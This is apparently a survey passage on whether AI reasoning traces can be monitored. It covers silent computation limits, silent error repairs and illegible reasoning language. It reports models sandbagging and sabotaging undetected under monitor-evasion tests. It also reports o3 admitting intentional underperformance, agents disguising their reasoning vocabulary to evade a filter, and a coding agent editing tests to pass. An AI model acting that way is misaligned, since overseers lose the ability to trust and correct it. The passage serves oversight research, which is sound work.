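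Small models have trouble doing steps without writing them down, even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a question seven short sentences long. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, three more say that other people were born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers were right about half the time, and they lost most of that advantage over guessing when the question came with 500 tokens of background text. An overseer of a small model therefore has little reason to assume that the model silently did a step missing from its written reasoning, especially if it had a lot of other text to read.

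Large models, too, could do only a few steps without writing them out, at least until recently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether models could add up the values attached to several keys without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could not reach 80 per cent accuracy with more than six keys. They handled many more when they could reason in writing.

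### The no-writing time horizon

Gould, Ward and colleagues made a broader measurement in *Think Fast* (2026), which they summarise in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

The results are time horizons, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR uses for models that can write out their reasoning. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year since 2019, which implies a horizon of a second or two for GPT-2.

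Until GPT-4, horizons with and without writing grew at similar rates. Since then, the horizon with writing has grown about twice as fast. Models can do more without writing than before, but this is a shrinking share of what they can do. On the longest tasks a model can manage, its trace should still contain much of the work.

If the yearly doubling continued from GPT-5.5, the no-writing horizon would reach about six minutes in 2027, 12 in 2028 and 24 in 2029. This is only an extrapolation from 14 models, and a new network design could speed up the growth.

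A model with a three-minute horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person three minutes, though it may succeed at some much longer ones. A missing step that would take a person less than three minutes may therefore still be too hard for the model to do without writing. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a network. A person might spend three minutes looking up a fact that the model recalls at once, but adding seven small numbers, which takes a person well under a minute, was too hard for leading models in 2025 without writing out steps. Gould and colleagues suggest that developers track the no-writing horizon as a lower bound on the reasoning a model could do without revealing it to an overseer.

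### How deep a single pass can go

A Transformer has to write down long chains of steps because a result from a high layer can return to a lower layer only through a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of basic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that a model can carry out without passing through readable text.

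Operations that run in parallel don't add to the depth. A network can add eight numbers in three rounds, by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last two. So it can do a lot of work without writing anything down if the work divides into parts. Computer scientists believe that some problems don't divide this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a kind of planning as an example. They calculated a depth of at most 4,490 operations for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and at most 11,662 for the largest.

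Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer, using a similar definition:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers and a d of 4,096, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d raises this by only 5 per cent, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open reasoning model exceeds 17,000.

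The amount of reasoning models can do without writing it out has grown faster than their depth. Sheffield and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the no-writing horizon, doubling every year, has grown about eightfold in the three years since. Newer models must be getting more out of each pass, perhaps by recalling more or by doing more work in parallel. Training can also teach a model to do several formerly written steps in one pass without adding depth. A developer therefore can't work out from the number of layers how large an innocent gap in the written reasoning may be, and has to measure what the model can do.

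Other designs could raise the limit. In a looped Transformer, the same layers run several times before the model writes a token, and each loop adds to the depth. Models that reason in internal states instead of words can reach much greater depths, because each state feeds the next without becoming text. For some designs, the depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't. An overseer of a much deeper model could no longer argue that a long calculation must have left something in the trace.

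### What this means for an overseer

As a model's no-writing horizon grows, it can skip steps it once had to write. More of its honest traces will then have missing steps, so an overseer that flags every missing step will raise more false alarms, even if the model is no less honest than before. Researchers face a related problem when they measure faithfulness by deleting steps from a trace, because a capable model can work out the deleted steps again.

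The gaps in written reasoning also get larger with newer models. Silent computation could not have explained a missing step that would take a person a minute when GPT-2 was new, but it is a reasonable explanation for GPT-5.5. An overseer's estimates of how much a model can do silently will soon be out of date unless it updates them, and it needs separate estimates for different kinds of step. For a particular flagged trace, a developer can run the same problem with no written reasoning allowed to see whether the model can do the missing step.

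However, a model's ability to reason without writing doesn't show what reasoning it did. The coding agent that edits a test file without explaining why may have noticed that the test contradicts the project's documentation, which might take a person a minute or two, or that changing the test is the easiest way to make it pass, which might take a few seconds. Both thoughts are well within a three-minute horizon, so the agent could have had the honest reason or the dishonest one without writing either. An overseer that accepts "it could have done this silently" as an excuse would therefore also excuse cheating.

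A very large gap in the written reasoning has fewer possible explanations. If an agent solves a problem that would take a person a day, and its trace covers only an hour of that work, it probably didn't do the rest silently. It may have remembered the solution, found it in a file, or reasoned in wording the overseer couldn't follow. None of these is necessarily concealment, but the overseer has good reason to check the agent's log for the source of the answer.

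Small gaps in a trace are harder to judge, and OpenAI's newest released model, GPT-6 Astra, makes this problem more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. But those are also the tasks where a model is most likely to leave steps unwritten for innocent reasons, so an overseer can't assume a gap is innocent just because the task was easy.

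The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra is much better than Sol at doing things with no chain of thought. It also quotes Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), which says that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring traces is "progressively diminishing". The reason for the decline isn't clear. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, since some reports suggest Astra is a looped Transformer. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it normally does. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still says the results make it more important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their traces.

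## Errors repaired without comment

An honest trace can contain a plain mistake that has no effect on the answer. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 jars, someone takes 20 jars away, and a model has to say how many are left. It writes:

> 12 boxes of 8 make 98; 20 are removed; 76 remain.

The answer of 76 is right, because 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 20 = 76. But an overseer that recomputes the last step from the written numbers gets 98 − 20 = 78, and nothing in the trace explains the difference.

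This is a silent repair: a later step or the answer corrects an error without saying so. Several things could have happened inside the network:

- It computed 96 and subtracted 20 from that, but wrote 98.
- It got the product wrong, but went back to the question for the last step and worked out 12 × 8 − 20 afresh.
- It already knew the answer, and the working made no difference.
- It used 98 and got the subtraction wrong too, so that the two errors cancelled out. This is luck and not really a repair.

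Cheating is hardest to rule out when the model already knew the answer. It may have remembered the problem from training or copied 76 from an answer key it was not supposed to open, and it could write the same line in both cases. The text sometimes contains a clue. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an invented example in which a trace works out 55 − 40 as 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct 15. This is more suspicious than a stray 98 because it suggests that the model had the answer first and made its working fit.

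### Planting errors in correct solutions

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the main early experiment on such repairs, reported in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B math word problems from four datasets, and kept only solutions with valid reasoning and a correct answer. They then changed a number in each solution, usually by one, two or three, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. They chose numbers that would lead to a wrong answer if the model continued without correcting the error.

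Three students read the responses and sorted the successful recoveries by hand. Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the model apologised for the error, redid the calculation or simply wrote the correct value next. They call it unfaithful if the answer came out right but the text did not show how, as with the boxes. The faithful group still includes silent repairs, since a model can redo a sum without mentioning the error, so "visible" and "unexplained" are better names for the two groups.

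The table shows results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of responses with a visible repair, and the second is the percentage with an unexplained repair. Nearly all the remaining responses gave a wrong answer.

| Planted error | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number raised by 1 | 51 / 28 | 3 / 65 | 3 / 29 |
| Number raised by 101 | 81 / 17 | 2 / 88 | 7 / 72 |
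| Number changed by up to 3 | 52 / 27 | 3 / 66 | 1 / 41 |
| The same, after garbled text | 69 / 14 | 1 / 97 | 1 / 52 |
| The same, with a warning | 65 / 15 | 16 / 61 | 4 / 38 |

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones, presumably because a number that is off by 101 is easier to notice. GPT-4 usually left some sign of the repair, but Claude 3 Opus hardly ever did, even when it recovered from nine errors in ten. An overseer that had learned from GPT-4 to expect a comment or a fresh calculation would have misjudged most of Claude's repairs.

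To garble the text, Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters before the error but left the numbers unchanged. They expected typing mistakes to make a model more likely to notice other mistakes, and recoveries did become more common. In the warning, they told the model to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes". This had less effect on the total number of recoveries, but all three models made visible repairs more often.

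The position of the error also mattered. Yee and colleagues tested this only on GPT-4, with three kinds of error:

- Copying errors change a number that appears correctly earlier on, for example in the question. GPT-4 recovered from 95 per cent of these on GSM8K.
- Calculation errors change a result where it first appears, like the 98 in the boxes example. It recovered from 79 per cent.
- Propagated errors change a result both where it first appears and where the solution uses it again. It recovered from 26 per cent.

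Repeating a wrong number makes it look right, but repetition reduced visible repairs much more reliably than unexplained ones. On ASDiv and SVAMP, two of the other problem sets, visible repairs fell from over 50 per cent for calculation errors to about 15 per cent for propagated errors, while unexplained repairs rose from just over 20 per cent to about 40 per cent.

A model can also correct only part of an error. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's $125 to $123, which made Daisy's amount $173 instead of $175. When the model calculated the total, it changed Samantha's amount back to $125 but left Daisy's at $173, and answered $398 instead of $400. It didn't mention the error or the correction.

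### One mechanism or two

Yee and colleagues infer that visible and unexplained repairs come from separate mechanisms. They borrow the argument from neuroscience, where researchers treat a factor that affects two abilities differently as evidence that the brain handles them separately. Larger errors made visible repairs more common and unexplained ones less common in GPT-4, but had the opposite effects in Claude 3 Opus.

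This is suggestive, but it could arise partly because a model detects errors and mentions only the glaring ones. Larger errors would then turn unexplained repairs into visible ones, as they did in GPT-4. This explanation doesn't fit Claude, which repaired more errors but showed fewer of the repairs. Yee and colleagues also write that whatever increased one kind of repair decreased the other, but in Llama 3 larger errors increased both.

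If visible and silent repairs come from separate mechanisms, a developer who trains a model to announce its corrections may leave most of its silent repairs in place. The warning had roughly this effect on Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K, where visible repairs rose by 13 points but unexplained ones fell by only five.

### Telling silent from announced

The students had to read every response because Yee and colleagues could not build an accurate annotator with the models of 2024. Jia and Mu (2026) had similar trouble in a more recent experiment, reported in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and had another model, Claude Haiku, sort the continuations. On GSM8K, Gemma ignored the altered step and reached the right answer without comment in 94.5 per cent of cases. It announced a correction in 1.6 per cent and followed the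 error to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent.

How many recoveries Haiku judged silent rather than announced depended heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu had it judge the same recoveries, from all their tests, under four versions of the prompt, and the share it called silent ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97 per cent of them, so the distinction is clear enough. An overseer told to look for unannounced corrections may therefore find very many or very few, depending on how its developer words the request.

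Gemma made fewer repairs on harder problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it followed the error to a wrong answer in 41 per cent of cases. An overseer that only checks whether the answer follows from the trace would pass many of those cases, because an answer of 78 follows from the mistaken 98. It would also flag a model that wrote 98 but correctly answered 76.

### Searching for repairs nobody planted

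Experiments with planted errors do not show how often models repair their own mistakes. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) searched unedited solutions for such repairs, which they call restoration errors. Five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved about 23,000 problems: the 8,792 in GSM8K, 12,500 harder ones from MATH, and 1,761 in mathematics and physics from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The models numbered their steps so that a program could separate them.

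Claude 3.5 Sonnet then examined the solutions in several passes. It selected those with correct answers, checked each step for mistakes, and classified each mistaken step by whether the solution used it, dropped it or silently corrected it. It reviewed the steps marked as silent corrections again, one at a time, and judged whether each was critical to the answer.

The search found few cases. On GSM8K, the rate among correct solutions ranged from zero for DeepSeek V3 to 0.12 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. It was between 0.4 and 2.1 per cent on MATH, and between 0.2 and 2.1 per cent on the MMLU questions.

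In one example, Raj cuts bananas from a tree, eats 70 and has "twice as many remaining in his basket". GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, then reached the right answer without mentioning the earlier equation.

Arcuschin and colleagues found no evidence of silent repair beyond cases where the model had probably memorized the problem. The problems were public before the models' training data ended, so the models could have seen the answers. One of their examples from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, looks very much like recall. An experimental Gemini model calculated that a side of a triangle was 22, then stated in the next line that it was therefore 28, which is the correct answer but had not appeared anywhere in its working.

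But the dates show only that a model could have remembered an answer, and in the banana solution GPT-4o seems more likely to have gone back to the question. It explained its figure of 140 by saying that Raj had twice as many bananas in his basket as he had eaten.

The counts are also uncertain. Claude flagged a solution in which Llama said that a javelin thrower must stand at least one foot beyond the reach of a dragon's flames to be safe. The remark is odd but hardly a mistake, and Llama ignored it in the rest of the solution. Claude may also have missed real repairs.

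Human writing can be flagged for the same reason. When Arcuschin and colleagues tried a related detector on the official Putnam solutions, it flagged many of them because of typos. A mathematician who writes the wrong subscript and then continues with the right one has silently repaired an error, and nobody would suspect them of hiding it.

### Why planted errors get repaired more often

The two sets of results are consistent because they measure different things. Yee and colleagues planted errors in a model's text and measured how often it recovered, while Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often an error and a silent repair occur together in ordinary work. Recovery from planted errors shows that models can make such repairs, but is weak evidence of how often they do. If a model makes a slip of this kind in one solution out of 100 and silently repairs 60 per cent of its slips, only 0.6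 per cent of its solutions will contain a silent repair.

A model's answer can also differ from its reasoning because the model corrects an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the same reasoning models with and without planted errors. When they planted an error, the trace began with a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the model continued from there. In one case the trace ended at $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

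Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained to imitate it) corrected the error silently in 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K problems and openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43 per cent and silently in 20 per cent.

When no errors were planted, the models rarely reached a right answer after a wrong trace. This happened on 1.9 per cent of GSM8K problems for the smallest R1 model and less than 1 per cent everywhere else, partly because the models made few errors. But the figures of Phan and colleagues imply that even when the models' own reasoning ended at a wrong result, they gave the right answer at most 11 per cent of the time. They were much better at repairing planted errors than their own.

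This makes sense if a repair requires the model to have the right value available. A model that can solve a problem can easily recover from an error like 3 + 4 = 6 that someone else inserted. When the model makes its own error, it has often misunderstood the problem and so doesn't have the right value. An overseer should therefore expect silent repairs mostly of slips on easy steps, and be slower to accept that explanation when the model reaches a correct answer to a hard problem despite failed reasoning.

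Phan and colleagues also checked whether memory explained the recoveries. The models still recovered on new, non-public problems. They recovered even when the experimenters hid the question and left only the faulty trace, which suggests they were not simply solving the problem again from the start.

Models do not always repair errors silently, however. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), which used tasks such as a four-by-four sudoku, no model corrected an error without first writing that it had found one. The experimenters checked only the two steps after the error for the admission and the correction, so they would have missed a later repair.

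### The right value inside the network

One explanation of the boxes example was that the network had 96 all along but wrote 98. Researchers can look for this by training probes to read numbers from the network's internal activity. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover both the result a model was going to write and the correct result, even when the two differed.

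Models' internal states also carry some sign that their reasoning has gone wrong. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on these states to tell correct reasoning traces from incorrect ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly about 95 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the text did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for both, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for incorrect ones.

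A model may not use a signal that a probe can read. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to fix the errors, including strengthening it inside the network and asking the model to correct itself, and all four failed. Phan and colleagues had more success with planted errors. They calculated the average difference between the network's activity when it silently repaired an error and its activity when there was nothing to repair. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50. When they translated the difference into words, the closest matches included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait", the sort of words the model would have written if it had announced the repair.

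These findings make an innocent explanation of the 98 plausible, but a probe couldn't confirm it. It might find 96 in the network, but it would also find the right number in a model that had copied 76 from an answer key despite being able to do the sum.

### A wrong file name in the plan

Agents can make the same kind of repair. Suppose a coding agent lists the files in a folder, including `dates.py`. It writes that it will fix `date.py`, then runs a command that edits `dates.py`. An overseer that compares the plan with the command finds that the agent named one file and changed another. This resembles a copying error, since the right name is already in the agent's log. GPT-4 recovered from at least 95 per cent of copying errors on all four sets of word problems. Jia and Mu say their method applies to agents that receive wrong steps from tools or other agents, but they tested only questions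 with known answers.

The overseer can check whether `date.py` exists. If it doesn't, the agent couldn't have edited the file it named, and a misspelling in the plan is the simplest explanation. If both files exist, the overseer needs to know which one the task required the agent to change. The agent may have planned the right edit and then put the wrong filename in the command, or it may have always meant to change the other file and named `date.py` because nobody would object to that.

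The overseer can tell which number was the mistake in a word problem because the problem has a correct answer, but an agent's task often has no correct answer to check against. When the agent from the earlier example says it will fix a function and edits the test instead, the edit is a repair only if the test was wrong and the function was right.

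## Reasoning that does not read like human thought

The coding agent that edits a test file might have written its reason in its own shorthand, such as "spec=0, t stale → t-side fix". An overseer who knew the shorthand could tell that the agent blamed the test, but any other overseer would see only symbols between the plan and the edit.

### What the odd text looks like

Many of the best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) discusses several of them. In the mildest, an ordinary word has a slightly different meaning. While considering whether to give deliberately poor predictions, o3 wrote that it wanted to "appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might check on it. Other passages are hard to read as thought at all, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow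 illusions illusions marinade". Some of these words are far more common in o3's reasoning than in human text. When o3 worked on science puzzles, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common.

GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, wrote similar things during an evaluation by METR. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints a passage that includes "Ear illusions" and several sentences with stray quotation marks where a word should be. GPT-5 also wrote long runs of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, but nobody has established what they were for.

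Models also mix languages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that non-Latin scripts made up 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016 per cent of GPT-5's. The foreign words often made sense in context, much as they do when bilingual people switch languages.

The most extreme published example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without extra safeguards. Late in training, the model began reasoning about a card puzzle in plain language, but its reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. It joined words and card symbols with hyphens and arrows, added rows of skulls, called the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER", and swore in German. Similar passages appeared in a few training tasks that involved long reasoning. The model usually returned to ordinary language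 shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

Such passages are rare. Most of the model's difficult reasoning is dense, telegraphic and full of jargon. Users call this style "Claudish". In an example Sullivan and Koller give from an online translator, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge.

### Six possible causes

1a3orn proposes six causes, any of which could act together, and suggests ways to test for each. One test is to remove the odd text and see whether the model does worse, but 1a3orn explains what the result would mean for only three of the causes.

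The model may have developed a more efficient language, using words in new senses because this helps it reach right answers. These senses move further from ordinary usage as training continues. If so, removing the odd words should make the model much less accurate. Their frequencies should also follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, a pattern found in human languages in which a few words are very common and the rest become steadily rarer.

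The odd text may be a by-product of reward, which 1a3orn calls a spandrel. Training strengthens everything in a successful response, whether or not it contributed to the success. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning, training makes both the reasoning and the repetition more likely. If so, removing the repetition should do little or no harm.

Odd text may also help a model clear its context. What a model writes next depends heavily on what it has just written, so it can get stuck on a failing approach. Writing filler pushes that approach further back in the context. In one trace, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane, added "Let's step back", and went on to finish the task. If this explanation is right, the odd text should come in large blocks, and models with tools should produce less of it because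 they have other ways to break a pattern. Removing the text should reduce performance somewhat, or at least make it less likely that one of several attempts succeeds.

Of the six explanations, only deliberate obfuscation amounts to concealment. 1a3orn finds it implausible unless developers train on the content of traces, and points out that a model hiding its thoughts should write more oddly when people are likely to be checking. o3 did the opposite with "marinade", using it less on alignment puzzles, where a check is more likely, than on the science puzzles. Its rate on the alignment puzzles was still 6,943 times the rate in human text. 1a3orn doesn't say what removing the odd language would show here. But a model that disguises its reasoning still needs that reasoning, so removing it should hurt performance a lot, as it would if the model were using a more efficient language. A removal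 test therefore can't distinguish an innocent private language from one meant to deceive.

Language may also drift for no reason, as it does among people cut off from other speakers. If so, requiring the model to write normally should not hurt its performance. DeepSeek found that rewarding its R1 model for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, so 1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation. Removing drifted words would presumably still hurt performance, because they mean something to the model, but replacing them with a plain translation should not.

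Finally, two learned tendencies may conflict. Each works well alone, but an unusual question triggers both, and the resulting text is incoherent. If so, odd text should be most common on questions that combine topics the model usually meets separately, and it shouldn't increase much during training. Removing the odd text should do no harm and might help.

1a3orn's doubts about obfuscation seem reasonable for o3's vocabulary, but Anthropic has since reported a case of it. Several copies of Mythos 5 were working on mathematics problems when they accidentally shared a folder and resources and began to shut down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping them, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic saw this kind of conflict only once, and the agents were trying to finish their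 assigned problems. It was still concealment, because they disguised their reasoning to avoid the filter they believed was reading it.

### What happens without the odd text

Jose (2025), whose work Sullivan and Koller cite, ran the main removal experiment. He first tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Claude. The other four were ordinary models or models distilled from R1.

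To score legibility, Jose split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each chunk graded separately, with higher scores for less legible text. Chunks that scored 3 were somewhat condensed, and those above 5 were hard to monitor. In a chunk that scored 5, R1 wrote of a chemistry question that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". In one that scored 8, it reached its answer among unrelated words from several languages.

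Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from which DeepSeek made R1, almost never wrote them, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The final answers were always legible. The traces usually began clearly and became less legible as they went on. They were less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for the traces being longer on those questions.

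In the removal experiment, Jose cut off QwQ's traces where they first scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately. It gave 36 per cent more wrong answers. This suggests that the illegible text helped the model, but the cut also removed any later legible reasoning and stopped the model from finishing. A better comparison would cut legible traces at the same points. Models also do slightly worse when they have to continue from a trace they wouldn't have written.

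Jose then had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether its less legible attempts were more often right. They were on some questions and less often right on others, and the average correlation was close to zero, at 0.061. If the odd text were a better language for reasoning, the illegible attempts should have been right more often. But attempts that are going badly may also run longer and become less legible, which would cancel out any advantage from the odd text.

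Jose suggests an explanation somewhere between a superior language and a useless by-product, neither of which fits the two results together. Each token the network writes gives it another forward pass, so a meaningless word may let it do useful computation that the word doesn't express. An overseer could then learn nothing from text that the model needed.

Other researchers have read hundreds of traces from open models and found little that was comparable, and some suspected that the companies hosting the models for Jose had set them up badly. In the legibility tests by Emmons and colleagues, Qwen3 235B scored about 97 per cent, and no trace from any model they tested scored below 2 out of 4. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jose's findings. He treats Qwen3 as a special case because Alibaba had trained it twice on clean traces, once after a stage of reinforcement learning.

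### The dispute over the cause

A small experiment in 2026 gave some evidence against the idea that odd text in reasoning traces comes from length pressure, which would make a model pack more meaning into each token. If the idea were right, tokens in the traces should be less predictable than those in ordinary text, and so have higher entropy, which is measured in bits. Instead, the traces of Qwen3-4B had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than those of a similar model without reasoning training that had been told to think before answering. The traces of Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than several other kinds of text from related models.

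This is only weak evidence against compression. Training may first remove purely stylistic variety, which lowers entropy, and only later compress the reasoning, which raises it. Testing this would require measuring entropy repeatedly during training.

DeepSeek V3.2 provides better evidence, because its shorthand often saves no tokens. DeepSeek trained the model with a length penalty, and on long logic puzzles the model drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names. But "Dog" is one token and its abbreviation "Dg" is two. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. A model inventing a compressed language would be unlikely to choose abbreviations that use more tokens.

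The model seems to be imitating people's rough notes. In one trace, it wrote a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds like the right one. People often make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound on an English keyboard. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from people who do. On this view, traces like these are hard to read only in the way that someone else's notes are, because the reader expects finished prose.

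That may be true of DeepSeek V3.2, but it doesn't explain "illusions illusions marinade". Some researchers who have studied OpenAI's traces reply that the debate about new languages is beside the point, because the meanings of words shift by default when training rewards only the answer, and this is enough to mislead a reader. Before its safety training, o3 already used ordinary words in new senses, but without the long repetitions. The repetitions seem to have come from the safety training, so they are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does to language.

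These researchers attribute the more readable traces of other models to countermeasures by developers. DeepSeek, for instance, trained R1 on readable examples because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. Critics object that this theory is hard to test. Few developers say how they treat traces, so its defenders can explain any readable model by an undisclosed countermeasure. Jose's scores for R1-Zero and R1 were also close, at 4.59 and 4.30, which suggests that DeepSeek's countermeasures made little difference to legibility.

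Until this year, Claude was the main example of a capable reasoning model with clear traces. Anthropic has said it stopped rewarding traces directly with the Claude 4.5 models, although it still trained them on traces from earlier models. Defenders of the default view would expect illegible passages like those from Mythos 5 after such a change, but Anthropic also changed many other things between these models.

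### Whether readable traces must cost performance

Sullivan and Koller tried to settle part of the question mathematically. They define language drift, LD, as the gap between how people write and how the model writes, averaged over prompts:

LD = average of KL(human ‖ model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured here over the trace and the answer together, is small when the model gives high probability to what people would write and large when it gives almost no probability to some of what they would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on drift, because the model has to stay close to the examples. There is no such limit when training rewards only correct answers, because the trace can change in any way that leaves the answers right.

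They also prove that, for any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward. From this they infer that developers can't make frontier models more monitorable without making them less capable. But the proof doesn't show this, because their measure also counts better answers as drift. Suppose that people get a question right 80 per cent of the time, and that a model's traces read exactly like theirs. If the model is right 99.99 per cent of the time, the formula gives a drift of

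0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.0001) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9999) ≈ 1.34

If the model is right 99.9999 per cent of the time, drift rises to about 2.26, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The traces are equally readable at every error rate.

Sullivan and Koller answer that if a model writes like a person but correctly solves problems that people usually get wrong, it must be using the words in a different sense. This argument is somewhat persuasive for problems beyond human ability. But on problems that people can solve, the model could write a good human solution every time, which would be perfectly readable and still count as drift.

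Their experiment is more informative about overseers. They trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and worked solutions in others. Three other small models then read part of each trace, without the question, and predicted the trained model's answer. Their predictions were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after training on solutions for Llama and Gemma, but almost equally accurate for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly needed to learn to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn something new.

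Sullivan and Koller repeated the test with models that had gone through the same training from a different random start. These models also had more trouble following the reinforcement-trained traces of Llama and Gemma than the solution-trained ones. Each training run seems to have produced its own habits, so a developer can't assume that a model trained the same way will be able to follow the reasoning of the model it oversees. The small models in this experiment never wrote anything as strange as o3 did, and the experiment used only one set of problems.

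### How an overseer misreads odd text

An overseer that has learned from human writing will tend to give words their usual meanings. It might take "illusions" as a reference to deception, or "disclaim" as a refusal. In the card puzzle, the skulls and the talk of cancer could look like distress or hostility, although they seem to mark moves that led nowhere. An overseer may also see a mismatch that isn't there when a trace starts clearly, becomes illegible, and ends with a clear decision, because the reasons for the decision may all be in the illegible part.

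Ignoring odd text is risky too. Before o3 began repeating "vantage" and "escalate", it wrote in plain English that "we intentionally underperformed". An overseer that had learned to dismiss traces with odd text as noise could miss that admission. Some odd words are also useful clues once their meaning is clear. For example, an overseer that knows how o3 uses "watchers" could flag any trace containing the word for closer review.

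Nobody seems to have measured how often overseers wrongly flag honest traces because the language is odd. The closest figures concern a different mistake and come from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which reports how well three small models could tell correct traces from incorrect ones. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of incorrect traces caught and the share of correct traces accepted, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On GPQA's science questions, the three models scored between 51 and 57 per cent. For example, a monitor with a score of 55 per cent that caught 55 per cent of the incorrect traces would also reject 45 per cent of the correct ones.

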